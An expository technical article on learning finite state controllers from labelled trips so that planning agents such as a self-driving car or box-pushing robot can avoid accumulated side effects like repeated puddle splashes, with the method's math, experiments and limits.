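# Handling history-dependent negative side effects with finite state controllers

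## Side effects that depend on history, and when the method applies

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an autonomous agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects and is missing from the agent's model of the world. The model is otherwise good enough for the agent's task. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house, and self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars' objective of avoiding obstacles was sound, but they didn't know that edging forward startles the birds, and engineers later added this knowledge. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository, lists further incidents with their setting,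 place and date.

Most research on negative side effects deals with harm that a single action causes immediately, but some harm builds up over a series of actions. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for such cases called controller-assisted safe planning (CASP). CASP learns a small finite state controller, which has a fixed number of memory nodes, from runs labelled harmful or harmless. The agent then uses the controller as its memory when planning. The method is part of a research programme on side effects led by Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

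### The car and the puddles

The running example is a self-driving car that has to reach its destination quickly while obeying the traffic rules. Its model covers everything relevant to that job but omits the fact that driving fast through a puddle splashes pedestrians. In the version Srivastava and colleagues test, a slow move adds two units to the total the car tries to minimize and a fast move adds one. This favors driving fast everywhere, including through puddles. The car's user will tolerate occasional splashes but not frequent ones.

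Srivastava and colleagues describe the car's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and a distribution $b_0$ over starting states. The word "Markov" refers to one property, that the next state depends only on the current state and action:

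$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

This is reasonable for driving, because where the car goes next depends on its position, speed and current action, not on the route it took to get there.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big],$$

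and $V^*$ stands for the best value that any policy achieves. Discounting makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. One complete run of the task, from start to finish, is a trajectory $\tau=\langle s_0,a_1,s_1,\dots,a_H,s_H\rangle$. Trajectories may have any finite length.

### Sorting whole trips into categories

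A side effect is Markovian if a single state and action determine it. "The car splashes whenever it crosses a puddle at high speed" is Markovian because the car's state and action at that moment determine whether the splash occurs. A side effect is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, if its category depends on the trajectory and can't be determined from the current state and action alone. "Too many splashes on this trip" is history-dependent because the car's state and action can be the same at the sixth splash as at the first.

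Whether a side effect is Markovian depends on how the designers represented the state. If the state included a count of the car's splashes, "too many splashes" would be Markovian, but the state has no such count because the car doesn't need one to navigate.

Srivastava and colleagues define categories of side effects over complete trajectories. Take every complete trajectory that is possible in the MDP, and divide the lot into $K$ sets that do not overlap and that together leave nothing out:

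$$\Lambda=\lambda_1\cup\lambda_2\cup\dots\cup\lambda_K$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a category of trajectories, and one category contains those with no side effects. A trajectory with several kinds of side effects generally goes into the category of the most severe one.

In the driving example, a trip has a mild side effect if the car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians nearby, for more than 25 percent of its route. The side effect is severe if the car drives fast through puddles with pedestrians nearby. All other trips have no side effect. Only the mild category depends on accumulation. A single bad action is enough to make a trip severe, and a Markovian rule could detect that action when it happens. The definition therefore includes Markovian side effects as a special case.

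Such a partition is too large to write out in full. On one route with 20 puddles, there are 38,760 combinations of exactly six that a car could speed through, and other routes add more. The agent is therefore given a sample of trajectories from each category and has to generalise from it.

The research programme defined side effects in terms of trajectories before it had a way for an agent to learn side effects of that kind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines a side effect through a function that gives the probability that it occurs for each trajectory and environment. The 2023 definition replaces that probability with a fixed category for each trajectory. It therefore assumes that the same trajectory always has the same consequences, which is one of the conditions for using the method discussed below.

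### Why a penalty or a bigger state is not enough

An agent can learn a penalty $R_N(s,a)$ for every state and action and plan to keep the total low, but these penalties cannot represent a threshold like the user's, which depends on the whole trajectory and does not split into a sum over its steps. Suppose the user does not mind up to five splashes but objects to the sixth. A trip with one splash must then have no penalty, so the penalty for any single splash must be zero, wherever it happens. A trip with twenty splashes would therefore have no penalty either. If a designer instead set a small penalty per splash, the car would go out of its way to avoid splashes that the user doesn't care about or, if the penalty were too small, drive through every puddle as before.

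The other remedy is to put the history into the state. This is probably the right choice if the problem stays small after the addition, but the number of states can grow quickly. To apply the 25 percent rule, the car needs one counter for splashes and another for steps. A 15-by-15 grid with two speeds has 450 combinations of position and speed. For trips of up to 30 steps there are 496 possible pairs of counts, which makes 223,200 states. The number grows even faster in the other test problem of Srivastava and colleagues, where a robot pushes a box across a room with a rug and the harm depends on how much of the rug is dirty at the end. The robot may cross the same spot twice, so an exact record has to show which cells are dirty, and a rug of 20 cells has more than a million patterns of dirt. Srivastava and colleagues warn more generally that the expanded state may make the main planning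 task intractable.

Changing the model also poses a practical problem, because designers usually learn about the side effect after deployment, when a change may require extensive testing to rule out new risks. CASP leaves the original model unchanged. It multiplies the number of states the planner has to consider by the number of memory nodes, but eight nodes or fewer were enough in both test problems. A memory this small can only approximate the full count.

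### Which remedy suits which problem

CASP is one of several remedies from the same programme, and many problems need one of the others. In *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, Saisubramanian (2023) lists three ways to plan around a learned model of side effects: rank the task above the side effects, bring in a human teammate, or set explicit constraints, as CASP does.

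The programme's 2019 work concerns a narrower fault, which arises when planners save time by using a reduced model that drops some of the possible outcomes of each action. If a dropped outcome happens anyway, the agent has no plan for it and must replan on the spot. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement that has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If its model leaves out the slide, the robot may end up replanning in traffic. The paper's remedy is to keep all the outcomes in states that are likely to lead to a dangerous state (a probability of at least 0.25 in the experiments) and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. This suits a designer who already has a full model and can say which states are dangerous. It doesn't help with the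 puddles, because the car's full model also leaves out the harm.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) addresses the case where the agent knows nothing about its side effects beforehand. In its method, LMDP (short for lexicographic MDP), the agent collects feedback on its actions, learns from it a penalty $R_N(s,a)$ that extends to states it has no feedback on, and then plans again with two objectives in strict order, the task first and side effects second. The planner finds the best value that the task allows, discards the actions that would lose more than a user-set allowance called the slack, and picks the least harmful of those that remain. Because the objectives are ranked, they don't need a common unit, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one dirty rug.

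In the 2022 journal article, Saisubramanian and colleagues extend this work with a comparison of ways to collect the feedback:

- In random queries, the agent picks a state and action and a human gives the exact penalty. This is informative but unrealistic, since few people can put a number on a splash.
- In approval, the human only accepts or rejects the action. A strict judge rejects anything harmful, and a lenient one rejects only severe harm.
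- In corrections, the human watches the agent perform its task and steps in with a better action whenever something goes wrong.
- In demonstrations, the human performs the task, and the agent treats every difference from its own plan as a sign of harm.
- In exploration, the agent tries out actions by itself, preferably in a simulator, and receives a penalty signal.

Corrections made good use of few samples but required constant supervision. Random queries and strict approval reduced side effects substantially with 500 samples. Demonstrations did not reliably help, because they provide no information about states the human never visits and contain too few examples of harm.

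LMDP turns feedback in any format into a penalty for one action in one state, so it is not useful for accumulated harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 article that their learning method cannot handle a trajectory whose penalty does not decompose into penalties for single steps. They leave the extension to such trajectories for future work, and CASP provides it.

The 2022 article offers another way to handle history-dependent side effects, which is to change the environment and leave the agent's learning alone. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) introduced the idea. The agent shows a human a few sample trajectories of its current plan. The human estimates the harm and looks for the modification, such as a protective sheet over the rug, that reduces harm the most after subtracting its cost. The agent plans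 again in the modified environment, and the two repeat this until the harm is tolerable or no further change is worth making. Because the human judges the plan as a whole, it doesn't matter whether the harm builds up over time. In box-pushing tests with 24 possible modifications, five or fewer sample trajectories were enough to find a change that prevented the harm and left the agent's policy intact.

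Environment shaping requires someone who controls the environment and is willing to rearrange it. In 2021 Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein ran two surveys of 183 respondents on attitudes to side effects, and Saisubramanian and colleagues cite them as evidence that users are generally willing to make minor modifications. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior, however. In the puddle example, control is the harder condition to meet, because a car's owner can't drain the streets the way a householder can move a rug.

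Much of the programme's later work concerns teams of agents. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause harm only in combination, for instance when several carry large shelves through a narrow corridor and block it for people. A central monitor computes the joint penalty and divides it among the robots. Each robot's share grows with how much it could have reduced the harm by changing what it controls, such as the size of its load, while the others stayed the same. Each robot then plans on its own, with the task ranked first as in LMDP. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), agents also rank the task first and allow a slack, but they learn by trial and error, using a form of Q-learning and models of human feedback.

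*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a single agent choose both where to ask for feedback and in which format. The agent favours regions where earlier feedback showed its predictions were wrong. To choose a format, it considers how much it has learned from that format, how much effort the format takes the user, and how likely the user is to answer. This could reduce the effort of collecting labels, but it does not carry over directly to CASP because the paper defines side effects as immediate. Rustagi and Saisubramanian likewise compute the penalty from the joint state at one moment, and neither paper addresses harm that accumulates over an episode.

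### A test of fit

Before collecting any data, a prospective user should check what kind of side effect is at hand. Srivastava (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, the first author's master's thesis, limits the method to side effects with the following properties:

- The side effect is frequent. The agent learns from labelled trajectories, and a rare harm supplies few of them.
- It is deterministic. If driving fast through a puddle damages the car every time, the damage qualifies. If it happens 30 percent of the time, it doesn't.
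- It is avoidable, meaning that some policy completes the task without it. CASP sets a tolerance for each category, a limit on how often the category may occur, and if no policy can meet the limits within the slack, the planner has no solution to return. LMDP minimises harm and sets no limit on it, so it still produces a policy in such cases. Environment shaping may remove the cause altogether.
- It is compatible with the task. The agent can cause the harm and still finish its job, which is also why designers tend to miss it.
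- It is not safety-critical, though too serious to ignore. CASP needs examples of the harm to learn from, and its limits apply to the expected frequency, so they rule out nothing on a particular trip. That may be acceptable for wet pedestrians. It is not acceptable for injured ones, and for safety-critical effects Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the usual response as a redesign of the model and extensive evaluation before the system goes back into service.

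The puddle problem passes on all counts, provided the car has enough slack to slow down or take another road.

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards of its task, so it only has to learn the side effects. The method also requires discrete states that the agent can observe and that contain everything the task needs. Srivastava and colleagues leave continuous states, partial observability and noisy training data to future work.

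The last and most questionable requirement is a labelling function, which gives a true-or-false value to every statement on a fixed list at each step of a trajectory. The driving example has four statements: the car is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, it is in a puddle without pedestrians nearby, it is moving at high speed, and it has reached the goal. The controller receives only these values. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the function comes with the problem, so somebody has to write the list. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that the designers did not foresee the harm, because the list has to include the features that produce it. The objection is weaker if the designers write the list after the first complaints, when they know roughly what went wrong.

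Even then, the function can only use what is in the state, the action and the next state. In the 2023 driving tests, the state already includes a variable for puddles and one for pedestrians. The car has no memory of its own splashes and no information that they are unwelcome. CASP supplies both, but it cannot supply a missing sensor. In the 2022 experiments with LMDP, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor surface from the box-pushing robot's state. The robot could no longer tell rug from bare floor, and it became worse at avoiding the harm. A controller whose list of statements leaves out puddles would have the same problem, however many memory nodes it had.

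## Learning a controller that recognises side effects

At every step of a trip, the controller receives the values that the labelling function gives to the statements on its list, called propositions. If $\Sigma$ is the set of propositions, the labelling function has the form

$$L: S\times A\times S\to 2^{\Sigma}$$

The observation $\sigma$ for a step is the set of propositions that are true, as determined by the state, the action and the next state. The four propositions in the driving example have 16 combinations, but only 12 can occur, because a puddle cannot both have pedestrians nearby and have none.

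### The parts of the controller

Finite state controllers are a common way to select actions in video games and robotics. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, describes one as a set of rules that each pair a node and an observation with an action and a next node. In one example, a controller moves a marker over towers of blocks until it finds a green block, and the same few rules work for any number of blocks.

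The controller in CASP outputs a side-effect category instead of an action. Srivastava and colleagues define it by seven parts:

- $\Sigma$, the set of propositions
- $E$, the output symbols: one for each of the $K$ categories (including "no side effect") and an empty symbol $\rho$
- $U$, the set of nodes
- $u_s$, the start node
- $u_\perp$, the terminal node
- $\delta(n\mid m,\sigma)$, the probability of moving from node $m$ to node $n$ on observation $\sigma$
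- $\omega(c\mid m,\sigma)$, the probability of outputting category $c$ when the controller moves from node $m$ to the terminal node on observation $\sigma$

For history-dependent side effects, the controller outputs $\rho$ until it reaches the terminal node, where it outputs a category. A category assigned earlier could be wrong. For example, a car that splashes on its first step but not its second has splashed on 50 percent of its steps, but if it drives cleanly for the next eight, it finishes at 10 percent. Fixed constraints prevent the controller from returning to the start node or leaving the terminal node, so each trip receives exactly one category. For Markovian side effects, the controller can output a category at every step.

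### A short trip through a hand-made controller

Under a simpler rule than the 25 percent one, a trip is severe if the car ever splashes near pedestrians, mild if it makes two or more splashes with nobody nearby, and harmless otherwise. A designer could write a controller for this rule with six nodes: start, terminal, "0 splashes", "1 splash", "2 or more" and "severe". Every probability in it would be 0 or 1. The table shows one trip. The observation lists, in order, whether the car is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, in a puddle without them, at high speed, and at the goal.

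| Step | Event | Observation | Move | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast on dry road | F, F, T, F | start → 0 splashes | $\rho$ |
| 2 | Fast through a puddle | F, T, T, F | 0 splashes → 1 splash | $\rho$ |
| 3 | Slow through a puddle | F, T, F, F | stays at 1 splash | $\rho$ |
| 4 | Fast through a puddle | F, T, T, F | 1 splash → 2 or more | $\rho$ |
| 5 | Fast on dry road to the goal | F, F, T, T | 2 or more → terminal | mild |

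Steps 2 and 4 have the same observation but lead to different nodes because the controller has memory. If there had been pedestrians at step 4, the controller would have moved to "severe" and stayed there until the end. The output depends on both the last node and the last observation because a splash may occur at the final step.

Nobody can write such a controller in advance for a side effect that is discovered only after deployment. The designers therefore choose the number of nodes, and the agent learns $\delta$ and $\omega$ from examples.

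### Collecting labelled trips

Each training example is a trajectory labelled with its category. Srivastava and colleagues say these examples can come from the agent's own exploration, human feedback, or records from past deployment. A person labels the trajectory as a whole and doesn't have to find the step at which the harm became too much. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* uses the same kind of label, on the grounds that a numerical cost is harder for designers to specify.

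Srivastava and colleagues collected trips with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the original plan. In the navigation tests, the original plan caused a severe side effect on every simulated trip, so without the random actions all the examples would have been in one category. Saisubramanian and colleagues tried exploration probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in their 2022 experiments.

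This way of sampling may produce few examples of the careful, purposeful trips that the agent should make after it replans, because the sampled trips resemble the original plan when ε is small and wander when it is large.

### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

If the data showed which node the controller was in at each step, learning would be a matter of counting. To estimate $\delta(n\mid m,\sigma)$, one would count how often the controller received $\sigma$ in node $m$ and what share of those times it moved to $n$. But the data contain only the observations and the final category. For a trip with observations $\sigma_0,\dots,\sigma_T$ and category $c$, the probability of one particular sequence of hidden nodes together with the category is

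$$\delta(u_0\mid u_s,\sigma_0)\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-2}\delta(u_{t+1}\mid u_t,\sigma_{t+1})\;\,\delta(u_\perp\mid u_{T-1},\sigma_T)\;\omega(c\mid u_{T-1},\sigma_T)$$

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard method for fitting a model with hidden variables. It starts from random values of $\delta$ and $\omega$, uses them to estimate how likely each node was at each step, recomputes $\delta$ and $\omega$ from those estimates, and repeats. The initial values have to be random because nodes that start with identical values would stay identical.

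The forward pass computes $\mu_m(t)$, the probability that the controller is in node $m$ at step $t$ given the observations so far:

$$\mu_m(0)=\delta(m\mid u_s,\sigma_0),\qquad \mu_m(t+1)=\sum_n \mu_n(t)\,\delta(m\mid n,\sigma_{t+1})$$

The backward pass starts from the label. It computes $\beta_m(t)$, the probability that a controller in node $m$ at step $t$ will finish the trip at the terminal node and output the correct category:

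$$\beta_m(T-1)=\delta(u_\perp\mid m,\sigma_T)\,\omega(c\mid m,\sigma_T),\qquad \beta_m(t)=\sum_n \delta(n\mid m,\sigma_{t+1})\,\beta_n(t+1)$$

Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the probability of each node in light of the whole trip and its label:

$$q_m(t)=\frac{\mu_m(t)\,\beta_m(t)}{\sum_n \mu_n(t)\,\beta_n(t)}$$

Suppose a trip has the label "mild", and just before its final step the forward values are 0.6 for node A and 0.4 for node B. Both nodes lead to the terminal node with certainty on the last observation, so the backward values are the probabilities that the current $\omega$ gives "mild" from each node, 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. Multiplying the forward and backward values gives 0.12 for A and 0.36 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.48, gives node probabilities of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. From the observations alone, A was more likely, but with the label, B is three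 times as likely as A.

A similar product gives the probability of each move between nodes:

$$\xi_{mn}(t)=\frac{\mu_m(t)\,\delta(n\mid m,\sigma_{t+1})\,\beta_n(t+1)}{\sum_{o,p}\mu_o(t)\,\delta(p\mid o,\sigma_{t+1})\,\beta_p(t+1)}$$

The updates are then ratios of expected counts over all the trips. The new $\delta(n\mid m,i)$ is the expected number of moves from $m$ to $n$ on observation $i$, divided by the expected number of times the controller received $i$ in node $m$. For $\omega$, only the last step of each trip $r$ matters:

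$$\omega(c\mid m,i)=\frac{\sum_r \mathbb{1}[c_r=c]\;\mathbb{1}[\sigma_{r,T}=i]\;q_{m,r}(T-1)}{\sum_r \mathbb{1}[\sigma_{r,T}=i]\;q_{m,r}(T-1)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, suppose one other trip ends with the same observation but has no side effect, and node B has a probability of 0.05 there. The new probability of "mild" from B is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.05), or about 0.94, up from 0.9. Over many rounds, small shifts like this give the nodes distinct roles.

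The procedure is a variant of the Baum–Welch algorithm for hidden Markov models. Here the observations drive the moves between hidden nodes instead of being produced by the nodes, and the only informative output comes at the end. One round takes on the order of $RM^2T$ operations for $R$ trips of $T$ steps and $M$ nodes, because every step involves every pair of nodes. For 300 trips of 30 steps and seven nodes, that is about 441,000 operations, which is very little for a modern computer.

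The pseudocode in Srivastava's thesis stops a run when a round changes the objective by no more than 0.005. Because EM can settle on a local optimum, the pseudocode makes ten runs from different random starts and keeps one. Two indices in the thesis need correcting. The forward recursion uses $\sigma_t$ where the transition model requires $\sigma_{t+1}$, and in the update of $\delta$ for several trips, the sum in the numerator starts at $t=1$ while the sum in the denominator starts at $t=0$.

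### The two test problems

Srivastava and colleagues tested the controller on two problems from the programme's earlier work, both on a 15-by-15 grid. In the 2022 versions, each harmful action carried a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect or 10 for a severe one. The history-dependent 2023 versions put whole trips into categories instead.

In box pushing, a robot must push a box to a goal at the lowest cost. A move costs 1, picking up the box costs 2, and wrapping it in a protective sheet, which keeps the rug clean, costs 5. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot to a neighbouring cell. The side effect is mild if 1 to 25 percent of the rug is dirty when the robot finishes, and severe if more than 25 percent is. The state records the positions of the robot and the box, whether the robot is pushing the box, and whether the surface is rug or plain floor. It doesn't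 record whether the box is wrapped, so the controller has to store that as well.

In navigation, the car moves in four directions at low or high speed, with the same 0.1 chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell. The costs and side-effect categories are the same as in the running example.

Box pushing used 75 trajectories for training and 305 for testing. Navigation used 300 and 1,155, because its trajectories are longer and its rule is more complex. The table gives the reported share of test trajectories that the controller classified correctly, and the F1 score for the mild category. The F1 score combines the share of trajectories classified as mild that were mild with the share of mild trajectories that the controller classified as mild. The best possible score is 1.

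| Nodes | Box pushing: accuracy | Box pushing: F1, mild | Navigation: accuracy | Navigation: F1, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 0.48 | 67.0% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 68.0% | 0.49 | 66.7% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 69.0% | 0.52 | 74.3% | 0.67 |
| 7 | 86.0% | 0.75 | 89.3% | 0.85 |
| 8 | 91.4% | 0.84 | 92.8% | 0.90 |
| 9 | 91.3% | 0.89 | 91.7% | 0.86 |

Larger controllers take longer to train, so Srivastava and colleagues chose the smallest size that reached about 90 percent accuracy and did comparably well on every category. This was eight nodes for box pushing and seven for navigation, including the start and terminal nodes, which leaves six and five nodes to store what has happened on the way. Elsewhere in the thesis, Srivastava writes that 10 or 11 nodes were sufficient, which doesn't match the table, so it is sensible to try a range of sizes on any new problem.

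### How far to trust the accuracies

The reported accuracies are probably too high. The pseudocode selects the best of the ten runs by their accuracy on the test set, so the test set is no longer an independent check. The choice of controller size relies on the same figures. A third set of trips, used only for these choices, would solve the problem but would require more labels.

The accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. If the controller assigns each trip to exactly one category, accuracy is a weighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. It does in almost every row, so the two measures can't both describe the same predictions. For box pushing with seven nodes, for example, the accuracy is 86 percent but the highest F1 score is 0.80. If the F1 scores are right, the accuracy of the chosen controllers is between 83 and 86 percent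 for box pushing and between 85 and 87 percent for navigation. That is still good for so few labels, but roughly one trip in seven would be in the wrong category.

A controller with too few nodes has to treat different histories as the same. Going from six nodes to seven raised accuracy by 17 points in box pushing and 15 in navigation. A controller with too many nodes can overfit the training data, which Srivastava reports is why nine nodes did worse than seven in navigation. The table supports this only weakly, since accuracy in navigation fell by about one point from eight nodes to nine and hardly changed in box pushing.

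Gaps in the data can leave the update of $\delta$ undefined. The update for a node and an observation is 0/0 if the observation never occurs in the training trips while the controller could be in that node. A program that keeps the old value is then left with a random number from the start of the run. The program therefore needs a fallback, such as adding a small constant to every count, which makes all moves equally likely where there are no data. Gaps matter more for $\delta$ than for $\omega$, because the planner will rely on the controller's predictions for trips unlike those in the sample. Most gaps in $\omega$ are harmless because an observation without "goal reached" never ends a completed trip.

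### The limit of finite memory

A small automaton can represent a rule exactly if the rule needs little memory. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first, and always avoid coral reefs. From 1,000 sample runs, the learning algorithm recovered an automaton with the same structure as the true one and probabilities within 0.02 of the true values. Because the automaton represents the task and not the map, it still worked after the fish moved.

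The 25 percent rule is different: no finite controller can apply it correctly to routes of every length. Suppose a car begins with $n$ splashes in a row and then drives $m$ clean steps to the goal. The trip has a mild side effect if

$$\frac{n}{n+m}>\frac14,\qquad\text{that is, if } m<3n$$

After one splash and three clean steps, the share is 25 percent and there is no side effect. After two splashes and three clean steps, it is 40 percent and the side effect is mild. If a controller were in the same node after one splash as after two, it would give both trips the same category, which would be wrong for one of them. The same argument works for any two numbers of splashes. If $n$ is the smaller, $3n$ clean steps bring that trip down to 25 percent and leave the other above it. Every number of splashes therefore needs its own node, and because the number of splashes has no upper limit, no finite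 number of nodes is enough.

Letting the controller move between nodes at random doesn't remove the limit. After $n$ splashes, the controller has some probability of being at each node. Because there are finitely many nodes and infinitely many values of $n$, two values must give almost identical probabilities, so the controller cannot classify every trip correctly with a probability of, say, 0.9.

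The rule requires a counter, and a single running score is enough. The score rises by three for each splash and falls by one for each clean step, and the trip is mild if the final score is above zero. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines, which are finite state machines that use the same kind of labelling function but output rewards. Its example is a task that no ordinary reward machine can express, in which the agent has to observe the letter A some number of times, then B, then C exactly as many times as A. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) also makes counting possible, by adding memory and variables.

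Counters multiply the planner's states, just as putting the history into the state does. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this growth can severely slow training. They use a stack instead and limit the growth by giving the policy only the top few symbols. Neither approach replaces CASP's step of learning from labelled trips, because in both the designer specifies the machine, with the help of a language model in Bester and colleagues' case.

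If trip length is limited, an exact finite controller exists, but it may be large. For trips of up to 30 steps, the running score lies between −30 and 90, so it has at most 121 possible values. The controller in the navigation tests does the same job with five nodes, so it must group many scores together, and errors are most likely on trips that end close to the threshold. In box pushing, an exact controller for a rug of 20 cells needs a node for each of the 21,700 patterns with up to five dirty cells, plus one node for all patterns with more than five.

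The choice of rule can make the problem much smaller. For example, if the user accepts a fixed limit of five splashes per trip, seven nodes besides the start and terminal nodes are enough for trips of any length.

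## Planning with the learned controller

The agent runs the controller while it works and adds the current node to its state. A car at the same corner and speed can then drive differently depending on whether the controller is at "0 splashes" or "1 splash". CASP chooses an action for each of these expanded states by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns.

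### Pairing states with nodes

A joint state $(u,s)$ combines a controller node $u$ with an environment state $s$. The probability of moving from one joint state to another is

$$P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)=T(s,a,s')\;\delta\big(u'\mid u,\,L(s,a,s')\big)$$

The first factor is the probability of the environment's transition, and the second is the probability of the controller's. Suppose the controller is at "0 splashes" and the car drives fast towards a puddle, entering it with probability 0.9 and otherwise sliding onto dry road. Suppose also that after a splash, the learned controller moves to "1 splash" with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays at "0 splashes". The car then ends up in the puddle with the controller at "1 splash" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, in the puddle with the controller still at "0 splashes" with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and on dry road with the controller at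 "0 splashes" with probability 0.1.

The next joint state depends only on the current joint state and action, so the joint process is Markovian. The side effect, as the controller represents it, is also Markovian because the current joint state and action determine the probability that the trip ends on this step in a given category. The reward is still $r(s,a)$, which doesn't depend on the node, so the task doesn't change.

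This construction is common in planning for history-dependent goals. *LANTERN* (2026) uses a version of it with a deterministic automaton, so the second factor is always 0 or 1. *RECREG* (2026), which applies the construction to safety rules in reinforcement learning, points out that a policy without memory on the joint states is generally history-dependent on the original states.

CASP's controller is probabilistic, so the agent has to draw each next node at random. In the example, the agent misses one splash in twenty and drives on as if it had not happened. Srivastava and colleagues therefore describe their program as an approximation whose quality depends on the controller. Planning may also make the controller's errors matter more than they did on the test trips, because the planner searches for efficient plans that the controller classifies as harmless, and some of those plans will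 be efficient because they do harm that the controller misses.

### The linear program

The unknowns are occupancy measures, one for each combination of node, state and action:

$$y(u,s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(u_t=u,\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as visit frequencies, discounted by how far in the future each visit lies. With $\gamma=0.99$ they add up to 100 under any policy. The program looks for the occupancy measures with the highest total reward:

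$$\max_y\;\sum_{u,s,a} r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a)$$

The values must be non-negative and must correspond to something the agent can actually do. The flow constraints ensure this. For every joint state $(u',s')$,

$$\sum_a y(u',s',a)=b_0(u',s')+\gamma\sum_{u,s,a}P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)\,y(u,s,a)$$

The left side is how often the agent acts in the joint state, and the right side is how often it starts there plus how often it arrives from elsewhere, discounted by one step. All trips start at the controller's start node.

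The frequency of side-effect category $c$ is

$$y(c)=\sum_{u,s,a}y(u,s,a)\sum_{s'}P(u_\perp,s'\mid u,s,a)\;\omega\big(c\mid u,\,L(s,a,s')\big)$$

This takes every joint state and action from which the trip could end and multiplies how often it occurs by the probability that the trip does end there in category $c$. Each trip counts once, on the step that first reaches the terminal node. Two further constraints contain the user's settings:

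$$y(c)\le\alpha_c\quad\text{for every category } c,\qquad\qquad V^*-\sum_{u,s,a}r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a)\le\zeta$$

The first constraint keeps each category within its tolerance $\alpha_c$, and the second keeps the loss on the main task within the slack $\zeta$. As written, the program also limits the category "no side effect". This limit is unnecessary, and setting its tolerance to 1 removes it in practice, since a trip can contribute at most 1 to any category.

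The policy follows from the solution $y^*$ by division:

$$\pi^*(a\mid u,s)=\frac{y^*(u,s,a)}{\sum_{a'}y^*(u,s,a')}$$

If the plan never visits a joint state, this ratio is 0/0. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that any action will do in such states because the agent cannot reach them. A deployed car could still end up in one if its transition model is slightly wrong, so it needs a sensible default, such as driving slowly.

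### Why occupancy measures make the problem linear

Srivastava and colleagues point out that the tolerance constraints are neither linear nor convex in the policy's own probabilities. Suppose a trip passes two puddles, A and B, and has a mild side effect if the car splashes at both. A policy without memory splashes at A with probability $p$ and at B with probability $q$, so the side effect occurs with probability $pq$. If the limit is 0.1 (ignoring discounting), then $p=1$, $q=0.1$ is acceptable, and so is $p=0.1$, $q=1$. The policy halfway between them, $p=q=0.55$, gives 0.30, about three times the limit. A solver that adjusts $p$ and $q$ directly therefore has to search a nonconvex set of acceptable policies.

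Averaging the occupancy measures of the two acceptable plans works better, because the frequency of mild trips is 0.1 in both plans and so stays at 0.1 in the average. The division above turns the averaged measures into a policy that splashes at A with probability 0.55. At B, it splashes with probability 0.18 if the controller is at "1 splash" and with certainty if it is at "0 splashes". The probability of two splashes is therefore 0.55 × 0.18, or 0.1. A policy based only on the car's position would have to use the same splash probability at B in both cases.

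*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex after a change of variables like this one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the linear program for constrained MDPs to Altman (1999). CASP adds the learned controller and the formula for $y(c)$ to the program.

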